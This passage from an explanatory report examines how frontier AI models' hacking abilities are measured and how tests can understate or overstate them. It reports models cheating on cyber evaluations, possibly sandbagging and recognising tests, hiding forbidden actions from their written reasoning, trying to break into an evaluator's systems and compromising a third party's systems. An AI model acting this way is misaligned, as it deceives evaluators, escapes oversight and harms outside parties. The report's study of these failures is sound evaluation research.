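| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27% | Irregular |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% | Meta |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 0% | Google DeepMind |

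Epoch AI collected the Anthropic, Meta and Google figures and confirmed with Irregular that scores from different developers were comparable. Its figure for Mythos Preview is for the version Anthropic gave its partners in April, not the weaker early checkpoint. Google's report lists only a "v2" third-party benchmark, which Epoch AI identifies as this one.

That confirmation dates from June 2026, before Astra's result. The two OpenAI scores in the table come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which doesn't give the token budget, the number of attempts or the state of the safeguards. Comparing Astra with Sol is fairly safe, since Irregular reported them together. Astra's 22-point lead over Mythos 5 is big enough that Astra was probably the stronger model on these scenarios, but different settings could account for some of the gap.

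Smaller gaps in score are weaker evidence of a difference in capability. Astra's assessment used ten long scenarios, so each was worth ten points. If Anthropic's models faced the same ten, Mythos 5's lead of 7.5 points over Mythos Preview could have come from a single scenario. Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro both scored zero but may not be equally weak, because only complete runs count. The test may not stay useful for long, since GPT-5.3-Codex failed every scenario in February and by September Astra was completing more than half of its runs.

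Irregular also rates how hard its scenarios are. In Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, it describes a system in which the people who write a scenario score the skills each step requires, such as exploit development or staying hidden, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 10. The formula for combining n scores is:

step difficulty = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

A step's overall score depends mostly on the hardest skill it requires. For example, a step that scores 3.0 for exploit development, 1.9 for staying hidden and zero for every other skill scores 3.2 overall. Irregular acknowledges that the scale is subjective, though it provides written scoring guidelines and has colleagues review the scores. The ratings also describe how difficult a step is for people, which may differ from how difficult it is for a model.

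### Real software with no planted flaw

Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, released in June 2026, replaces simulated companies with real databases, browsers, routers and phones. Irregular sets the system, the objective and the starting position, but it plants no flaw and doesn't tell the model where to look. It also hides a flag that appears only if the model achieves the objective, so a program can confirm a success even though nobody knew the route beforehand. One of the harder phone challenges starts with an incoming text message and requires the model to gain access that survives a reboot.

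This is one of the few tests in which a model may have to find a previously unknown flaw and then exploit it. But some challenges use older software with a known flaw, so they test only exploit development. Irregular labels the two kinds separately in the benchmark but breaks down its results for Astra only by difficulty, so readers can't tell how much of the score came from finding new flaws.

As with ExploitGym, some challenges may be impossible, so nobody knows the maximum score. Irregular deals with part of this problem by recording partial progress. For example, it installs an app with an unusual name on a phone. If that name appears in the output of a model that should have access only to the browser, the model has probably found a leak.

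Because the route is unknown, Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge will be. Early results suggest that these predictions are inaccurate. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the Easy challenges, 15 per cent of the Medium and 17 per cent of the Hard, and Astra also did better on Hard than on Medium. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so that label may still identify harder challenges. Until Irregular recalibrates the other categories, the overall improvement from one model to the next is more informative than any category label.

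Scores from different times are also hard to compare. A challenge that required discovering a flaw becomes much easier once the vendor announces the flaw, and may become impossible once the vendor fixes it. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time, which rules out a long trend line like AISI's.

### Who controls the evidence

Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but doesn't guarantee them enough money. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a government loan, which brings CAISI's total to about $15 million, and puts AISI's budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply an AISI budget of roughly $80–90 million.

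Irregular's finances are less clear. Its Astra assessment praises OpenAI's commitment to testing but doesn't mention a fee or who approved the text. According to the Associated Press, developers can limit evaluators' access or stop using them, so Irregular, like academics who need early access, has a reason not to upset developers. The assessment concludes that offensive use of the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", so it isn't obviously lenient. But readers can't tell what a less cooperative tester would have written, or whether OpenAI would have invited one.

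Developers also decide when access begins, which matters more as tests get longer. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so ten such runs in sequence would take almost 18 days. Testers can run attempts in parallel, but they still need time to find mistakes in their set-up and start again.

Which version of a model a tester receives can change the result. Anthropic gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview after AISI published its first results, and the newer version completed a cyber range that no model had finished before. AISI reported both sets of results. A tester given only the first version would have published an accurate score for a model weaker than the one in use.

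The two governments differ most on publication. AISI's early policy statement, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, calls the institute an independent evaluator but promises to publish only a selection of its results. AISI holds back proprietary and security-sensitive information, so developers presumably have some say over what it publishes. According to Transformer, the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, although the testing continued. The Associated Press later reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

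Many outside results reach the public only through the developer. Five of the seven CyScenarioBench scores in the table come from the developers' own publications. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and its sister model Fable listed several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found less or shared less, or the companies may have left its findings out. Outsiders can't tell which, because CAISI's own reports are not public.

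### The classified American tests

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order gave CAISI's parent institute only a consulting role, and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

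The administration finished the voluntary framework for sharing models on time. An official confirmed this on 3 August in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and said the White House would discuss the framework with companies the next day. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. None of these reports establishes whether the classified tests were working or whether the NSA had rated any models.

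On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump that calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to check each developer's controls. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it creates no new regulatory requirements. Checking whether a company's controls work is different from measuring how well its model can attack a network.

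The test tasks are kept secret for good reasons, since developers could train on them and some would amount to instructions for an attack. AISI and Irregular keep theirs private too. The case for hiding the threshold is weaker, because a general description of what makes a model "covered" need not reveal any answers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. This would take extra time and money, but these centres don't depend on developers' fees. They also have secure facilities already, so somebody outside the NSA could check the tasks while keeping them secret.

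## Why can tests show less than a model can do?

Even an independent tester with early access can report a score far below what a model can do. A score describes a model working with particular tools, instructions and limits, and someone who improves these can often get much more out of the same model. This work is called elicitation, and the shortfall that remains is the elicitation gap:

elicitation gap = best performance a determined user could get − reported score.

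Nobody can directly observe the most a model can do. The nearest substitute is the best result anyone has obtained so far, so the gap between what a model can do and what a test showed is usually at least as large as measured. People find the gap only by trying harder than the original testers did.

### Refusals and giving up

Most tests count a refusal as a failure. For *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, AISI ran agents based on nine models on 71 private CTFs and examined the records of 6,390 attempts. One agent refused the task in 10 per cent of its attempts, and another set off its provider's misuse detector in 30 per cent.

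If refusals end a share r of a model's attempts, and it solves a share s of the rest, its score will be (1 − r) × s. For example, a model that solves half the tasks it doesn't refuse would score only 35 per cent if refusals ended 30 per cent of its attempts. Developers can avoid this by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they haven't trained to refuse.

Several of AISI's agents also gave up on hard tasks, declaring them unsolvable in about 30 per cent of their messages. Two used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, despite instructions to use one every time. Better instructions might easily fix these weaknesses. Models may also underperform deliberately. This is hard to rule out because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

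### Weak tools

The classic demonstration, from 2024, used CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests published by Meta that included small, computer-generated programs with memory flaws. The model saw a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would trigger the flaw, but it couldn't write out its reasoning or run the program. Models scored poorly, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

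Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. Their system, Project Naptime, gave models a code browser, a debugger, a Python interpreter and up to 16 steps to test ideas and correct mistakes. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer-overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the "advanced memory corruption" tests.

Those comparisons combine the effects of better tools and more attempts. Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's original prompt, so readers can separate the two effects for GPT-4 Turbo. A score of 1.00 means full marks on every task.

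| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The last column gives the results after Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended easy way to crash some of the programs, so part of the 0.76 came from a fault in the test. The scores in both memory-corruption columns also come from tests using software that detects crashes more reliably. That change alone had doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32.

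On the corrected tests, better tools and extra attempts each added 0.06 to the score when used alone, but together they added 0.29. A tester who tries one improvement at a time could therefore see little change and wrongly conclude that the model was near its limit. The wording of the prompt also affects scores. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a vulnerability, its buffer-overflow score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

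Later that year Palisade Research got a similar result on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from a hacking contest for high-school students. The benchmark's creators had reported that GPT-4 solved 40 tasks, and Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 it tried. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported that their agent solved 81 of 85, or 95 per cent. This simple agent reasoned before each command, made a plan partway through, and had common hacking tools, 30 turns and five attempts.

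The headline figures exaggerate the gap, because Palisade used newer models and left out 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. Comparing results for the same model, GPT-4o, is fairer. It solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten attempts with the benchmark's original agent design, and 79 in five attempts with Palisade's. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, since one of Palisade's agents, based on an older model, occasionally submitted flags from unrelated tasks. But GPT-4o had the same training data under both designs, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the improvement.

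Problems with tools still cause failures in more recent tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected examples from many kinds of agent evaluation. In some, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and supplying a missing tool often raised performance by over 10 per cent. They argue that testers should read the records of what an agent did, because a pass rate can't show whether the model or the set-up caused a failure.

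### Inviting other people to try

One team may overlook an improvement that another would find. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) tested whether open competition would help find such improvements. In March 2025, Palisade and Hack The Box held a contest with 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes for AI teams. Palisade set the difficulty so that its agent from the InterCode study would solve about half of the challenges.

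That agent solved 14 challenges, but four of the seven AI entries solved 19. One of the four took about 500 hours to develop and another took 17, while a third was just Anthropic's Claude Code with a prompt about CTFs. The challenges were too easy to separate these entries, and every challenge could be solved on the agent's own machine.

A larger contest the following week was harder. The best AI entry, from the team that had spent 500 hours, solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished in the top 10 per cent of more than 8,000 registered teams. Palisade's Claude Code agent solved only five. Petrov and Volkov blame their own software, because about two-thirds of the challenges required interacting with outside machines and it wasn't designed to do that. If Palisade had been the only tester, readers could easily have taken its score as the most the model could do.

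Open contests can also understate what AI can do, because the best attackers may not enter. Palisade invited nine start-ups that specialise in offensive AI, and none accepted, though one it hadn't invited took part.

### Small token budgets

Until late 2025, a small token budget lowered most scores only slightly, because models got stuck early and extra tokens rarely helped. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 joint study with Irregular, found that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

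AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. The last doubling adds as many tokens as were used up to that point, so testers have an obvious reason to stop early.

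The effect is especially clear on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. The strongest models completed more steps as their budgets rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. At 100 million, the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. No model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks. For some older models, the results beyond 10 million tokens come from only five runs, so they are less certain.

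More tokens don't always help. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates how much a small token budget shortens time horizons. The best models had an 80 per cent horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest ones first. The 14-hour estimate is rough, and probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's earlier horizon study took 12 hours.

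The token cap also makes progress look slower. For models released over the previous year, the growth trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. Lyptus's estimate of about three hours at a 50 per cent success rate is probably also too low, because its budget was two million tokens, according to The Decoder.

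### Few attempts

Letting a model repeat a task raises its score, but other ways of using the extra attempts can raise it more. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a small open-weight model a budget of eight hours on one high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36. The model's basic agent solved 58 per cent of 36 InterCode tasks in one attempt. The best use of the budget raised that to above 81 per cent.

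In the most effective method, the model read the record of its failed attempt and rewrote its instructions before trying again. This worked better than simply repeating the task, so even a pass@k score that allows many attempts can understate what a persistent attacker would achieve. Part of the 40 per cent gain comes from the extra attempts alone, because it compares several attempts with one. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers raise the number of attempts and turns until the score stops improving, and publish evidence that it has stopped.

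Much of this gain depends on the attacker being able to start again after a failure, which a live target may not allow. For such targets, Wei and colleagues counted only the first attempt and found smaller gains.

### No parallel agents

Most tests use a single agent, although an attacker could run a team. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested ARTEMIS, a system in which a supervising model assigns work to up to eight others at a time. ARTEMIS clearly outperformed single-purpose coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, which mostly reported the kind of weakness an automated scanner finds. However, ARTEMIS also reported more false positives than the human professionals.

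Comparing ARTEMIS with the other systems doesn't show how much parallel work contributed to its advantage. ARTEMIS could run for more than ten hours and the others couldn't, so some of the advantage may have come from running longer. To isolate the effect of parallel work, a tester would have to give a single agent and a team of agents the same model, tools and total number of tokens.

### No specialised training

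An attacker who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can train it further. Wei and colleagues had their model attempt 54 practice tasks, then trained it on the records of just 33 successful attempts. After five passes through these records, the model did better on the 36 unseen tasks than before, however many attempts it was allowed.

Ten passes gave a higher first-attempt score on the practice tasks, but the model's attempts became more alike, so extra attempts helped less. The practice and test tasks also came from the same high-school contest, so the result is good evidence that the model improved at that kind of puzzle but weak evidence that it improved at hacking in general. A richer attacker could use far more data and better training methods.

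### What developers disclose

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared what seven developers had disclosed about their elicitation for dangerous-capability tests. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described any of it. Both tested helpful-only versions of their models and named some of the tools they used. On cyber CTFs, Anthropic reported pass@30 and OpenAI pass@12. Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned none of these steps, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI reported no dangerous-capability tests.

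None of the seven reported training a model specifically for the tested task. Wei and colleagues, whose work OpenAI partly funded, found the same limits in the cards they compared. The tests described in the cards for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed repeated attempts but didn't let the model improve its own instructions or way of working.

Disclosure has since improved, but unevenly. OpenAI stated in its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max how many context windows the model could use. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to test its ability to run influence campaigns, and also mentioned a helpful-only version in its report on Mythos 5.1. But AISI observed in March 2026 that only some organisations reported their token, turn, time and cost limits, and Irregular still left such limits out of its September assessment of GPT-6 Astra. These details matter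 most when a score is low, because a low score can let a developer avoid expensive safeguards.

### Do attackers have the skill and the money?

Real attackers also have limited skill and money, so a score that specialists obtained with every advantage could overstate the risk over the next few months. This matters more for some parts of the gap between test results and what a model can do than for others.

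Cost is a weak reason to keep token budgets small. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made less progress.

Attackers pay for failed attempts too, so the useful figure is the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. At that price, ten full-length runs on The Last Ones would cost about $4,250. With three successes, that is about $1,400 each, which a ransomware gang could easily afford. A defended network would be harder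 to attack and so cost more. But attackers may not need the most expensive model, since the security firm XBOW found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often worked as well or better for less money.

A somewhat better objection is that getting strong results from a model takes skill. Palisade's second contest showed that a well-built agent could solve four times as many challenges as a poorly prepared one. But only one person has to build a good agent before others can copy it. Britain's NCSC has already linked a rise in attacks to widely available hacking frameworks. In RAND's later study, Sperisen and colleagues also got strong results from an ordinary coding agent with simple prompts.

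The objection is strongest for advantages that attackers can't easily copy. They can't retrain a closed model without its weights or a training service from the developer. On the public version, they face refusals and monitoring, which helpful-only tests remove. Against a live network, they may get only one attempt. In these cases, a maximal score is better treated as an upper estimate of what most criminals could do soon. It still matters for a release decision, because prices fall and methods spread while a model remains available, and a developer can't recall open weights.

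One solution is to match the effort put into elicitation to the attacker's resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that does this for the attackers the developer is worried about. The assessment gave this part of the framework 75 per cent, but recommended stating what resources the developer assumed those attackers had.

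## Why can tests show more than a model can really do?

Tests can also make a model look better than it is. Sometimes the score is wrong because it includes successes that don't show the skill the test was meant to measure. The model may have remembered the answer, broken the rules or benefited from a grading mistake. In other cases the score is right but people read too much into it, for example by treating success against a weakened browser as success against the one people use. Testers can often correct a wrong score by reading the records and running the test again. If people read too much into a correct score, the remedy is a more realistic test or a more modest claim.

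### Remembered answers

If the answers to a share c of the tasks have leaked into a model's training data (contamination), and the model always solves those tasks while solving a share s of the rest, then:

score = c + (1 − c) × s

A model that can solve 40 per cent of unfamiliar tasks would score 55 per cent if a quarter of the test's tasks had leaked and it solved all of those. Outsiders can rarely work out what share of the tasks leaked, and the developer may not know either.

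GPT-6 Astra earned a perfect score on ExploitBench, the set of 41 old V8 flaws, but in one documented case it did not exploit the flaw it was given. Astra received the flaw's description and repair, failed to build a working attack from it, and then took over the engine through a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI disclosed this in Astra's system card as an example of why the results might be "artificially inflated". ExploitBench gives full credit for taking over the engine, apparently through any flaw, whereas ExploitGym's judge would have rejected the attempt.

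This success is very weak evidence that Astra can attack an unfamiliar flaw. It is better evidence of what Astra could do to a company running old software, since attackers use published flaws too. OpenAI gave only this one example, so readers can't tell how many of the 41 results depended on memory.

Memorization doesn't explain every result on this benchmark. Bugcrowd, a security company, points out that Mythos Preview exploited one flaw that has no public exploit. Mythos Preview also exploited the flaw that Astra had failed to exploit, using an approach that human experts had dismissed as too complicated.

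OpenAI's newer set of 20 V8 flaws is a cleaner test because all of them were disclosed after Astra's knowledge cut-off. Astra scored 100 per cent on the old test and 39 per cent on the new one, but the drop doesn't show how much of the old score came from memory, because OpenAI scored the two tests differently. On the old test, OpenAI combined five attempts at each flaw and gave credit for partial progress. On the new one, it counted only full takeovers and must have averaged the results over several attempts, since 39 per cent of 20 flaws is 7.8.

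If OpenAI had counted the best of five attempts on the new test, Astra's average success rate of 39 per cent per attempt could have produced a score anywhere from 39 to about 92 per cent. The score would be 39 per cent if Astra always succeeded on some flaws and never on others, and about 92 per cent if every flaw were equally hard (1 − 0.61⁵ = 0.92).

Comparing Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is more informative. Sol scored 78.5 per cent on the old test and 5.5 per cent on the new one. OpenAI attributes the 5.5 to a limit of 300 turns, and reports that Sol reached 11.5 per cent when it ran into fewer limits. Astra scored more than three times that, so memory of old flaws can't explain its lead. It also found and used two zero-days during the test, which it couldn't have remembered because nobody had published them.

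Test designers can also avoid contamination by using privately developed software. SRE-Bench, a public reverse-engineering benchmark that OpenAI ran on Astra, uses 262 compiled files made from 19 such programs. Astra solved 88 per cent of the benchmark's tasks in one attempt. This is strong evidence that it can reverse-engineer software without relying on published answers, though reverse engineering is only one part of an attack.

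Models with internet access can also look up answers during a test. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to find known flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel, and to write an input that triggered each one. In early runs with internet access, GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 105. The records showed agents retrieving official fixes and, in one case, the original program that triggered the flaw. In the final offline runs, GPT-5.5 solved 106 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 72. The drop shows only roughly how much the lookups helped, because Lee and colleagues also changed the grading and the user permissions attacks ran with.

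Vals AI, which publishes model rankings, likewise reran its CyberBench test offline with a stricter grader and replaced the original results. But real attackers have internet access, so offline tests are less realistic. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately allows internet access when testing what a model could do in the wrong hands, so it has to watch for copied answers.

### Successes that break the rules

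AISI counts a model as cheating when it reaches its goal by a shortcut outside the task's scope or against the rules, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, each based on 475 runs.

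| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks that how developers train a model matters a great deal.

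An attempt to cheat may fail, or reviewers may catch it, so these rates don't measure how much cheating inflates scores. AISI's staff read the records behind its published capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating remains in them, though they can exclude only the cheating they notice. The rates in the table are minimums, because the automated monitor that produced them can miss cases. AISI adds that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect.

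Asking models about their cheating doesn't solve the problem, because in AISI's experiments they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87 per cent of its cases, and Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the past records of America's CAISI and found successful cheating in at least 0.3 per cent of runs on Cybench and 4.8 per cent on an internal version of CVE-Bench. In the CVE-Bench cases, the models satisfied the grader without exploiting the intended flaw. An extra 4.8 percentage points would matter little to a score of 90 per cent, but would inflate a true score of 10 per cent by about half.

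Cheating can distort a time horizon much more than it distorts a simple percentage score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate, using software tasks rather than cyber ones. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software, so the result depended on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

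| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every 4.2 months, as AISI calculated from METR's software results, that gap equals about 19 months of progress.

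Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success overestimates it. Excluding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which were already few. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

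METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. The outside evaluation therefore relied partly on the developer's own results.

In cyber tests, cheating can itself be evidence of offensive capability. A configuration mistake once made an AISI task impossible, and the model tried to break into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert, and AISI says it could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents went further and compromised a third party's systems while working on ExploitGym. Breaking into a real company's systems is more alarming than capturing a flag, so testers should report such runs as well as counting them as failures at the assigned task.

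### Grading errors

A model trying to trigger one flaw may crash the program through another, so a grader must determine which flaw caused the crash. Lee and colleagues compared three automatic graders with their own manual verdicts. The first accepted any crash. The second required the program to crash before the repair and exit cleanly after it, much as CyberGym does. The third was a language model that examined what happened on the flawed, repaired and latest versions of the program. The table shows how many of the 103 V8 flaws each grader credited.

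| Model | Any crash | Crash before repair, clean exit after | Language-model judge | Manual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 18 | 49 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42 | 16 | 36 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 | 17 | 23 | 23 |

Accepting any crash inflated GPT-5.5's score by 18 per cent and Opus 4.6's by 83 per cent, which made Opus 4.6, the weaker model, look much closer to GPT-5.5. The before-and-after rule made the two look almost equal, mostly by rejecting valid work. Across all models and targets, it rejected 204 of 464 genuine successes, some because the repaired program ended with a harmless error and others because the program still crashed from a related flaw. The rule may do less damage on CyberGym, which tests simpler programs.

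The language-model judge made no mistakes on the browser flaws. Across all targets, 99.1 per cent of the successes it credited were genuine, and it credited 97.2 per cent of all genuine successes. The people who built the judge also made the manual verdicts used to check it, so an independent check would be useful.

OpenAI was less satisfied with the public grader. When it ran the May 2026 version of SEC-bench Pro, which had 183 browser flaws, it found that the grader couldn't trace the causes of crashes accurately enough. OpenAI added an agent that reads the record of each attempt and checks whether repairing the targeted code stops the attack, and it reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. The two assessments may differ because they cover different versions of the grader, or because stronger models produce attacks that are harder to classify.

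A developer is well placed to make this kind of improvement because it has the full record of every attempt, sometimes including reasoning that outsiders can't see, and the money to run another agent on each one. Repairing the code and trying the attack again is also a better way to test the cause than reading a crash report.

A developer that grades its own model may bias the score. Staff may look harder for grading errors that lower the score than for errors that raise it, and a grading agent based on a similar model may share the tested model's blind spots. OpenAI's description of the new grader doesn't include how many verdicts it changed, or in which direction. Astra scored 85.4 per cent and Sol 79.1, a gap of about 12 flaws, so a modest number of errors favouring one model could affect the comparison. Scores from the new grader also can't be compared directly with those that other developers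 get from the public one.

Publishing scores from both graders would show how much the change mattered. Outsiders could also review the records, as ExploitBench did for the runs Anthropic conducted.

Correcting a faulty test doesn't always lower the score. In an earlier set-up, Lee and colleagues graded Linux attacks with full administrator rights, which an attacker would normally still have to gain. GPT-5.5 had 73 successes on flaws that an ordinary user can reach, but 49 of them failed when the researchers replayed them with an ordinary user's rights. When they enforced those rights from the start of a new run, however, the model solved 78 of the 98 tasks of this kind, so it had the skill even though its original successes were poor evidence of it.

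### Real successes in unrealistic conditions

In September 2026, Astra's published results included 100 per cent on ExploitBench and 38 per cent (86 of 226 challenges) on Irregular's FrontierCyber. The two scores would be compatible even if no ExploitBench success had involved contamination, because FrontierCyber doesn't tell the model where to look. OpenAI also reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The ExploitBench result therefore doesn't mean that Astra could break into anything.

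Switching off a target's protections can greatly change a test's results, as Wang and colleagues found when they switched them back on in ExploitGym. OpenAI's experts chose a browser as a hardened target, and Astra broke into it after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Testers therefore can't adjust results by a standard amount for missing protections, since a protection that stops one attack may only delay another.

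Many tests also give the model information that an attacker would have to find. Gooding points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that ExploitBench supplies the known flaw, its patch, and debugging tools. Its score therefore doesn't measure whether an agent could find a flaw in a fully deployed browser and break in by itself. SEC-bench Pro provides less information, but it still names the source files to examine, the type of flaw, and the expected error. Someone searching for a new flaw doesn't know whether a given file contains one.

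Giving a model the source code is realistic for Linux, whose code is public, but not for most commercial software. A high score on open-source code is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would do against closed-source products.

Tests can also overstate a model's ability by not penalizing wrong guesses. On SEC-bench Pro's V8 tasks, Opus 4.6 submitted 927 candidate inputs and solved 23 tasks, while GPT-5.5 submitted 100 and solved 49. Each model got credit for a task if any of its inputs worked. As with repeated attempts, this scoring is fair only if the attacker can fail unnoticed.

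The absence of active defenders matters more as attacks get longer. In a hypothetical example, a model completes a 32-step attack 30 per cent of the time with no defenders. If each step has an independent 5 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack, the model avoids every alarm only about 19 per cent of the time (0.95³²), and its overall success rate falls to about 6 per cent.

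The real reduction could be smaller, because a model that isn't penalised for noisy actions has no incentive to avoid them. But evasion seems to be harder for current models than breaking in. On Irregular's set of short exercises, Astra averaged 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws and on simulated network attacks, but 52 per cent on evasion. A test without defenders therefore leaves out one of Astra's weakest skills.

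Most tests also set a narrow goal. The testers tell the model what to retrieve, and the exercise ends when it submits the flag. A criminal has to decide which company is worth attacking, recognise which files are valuable, get them out and persuade someone to pay. Capturing the flag is good evidence that a model can do the technical work in that exercise, but almost no evidence about whether it can do those other tasks.

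## What do developers gain from a high or a low result, and what do they leave out?

Any tester can make the errors described so far, but a developer also gains or loses money by the result.

Critics accuse developers of exaggerating their models' hacking skills to impress customers, and also of playing them down to avoid restrictions. Both motives are real, and the same company can have both at once.

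### Why a developer might want a high score

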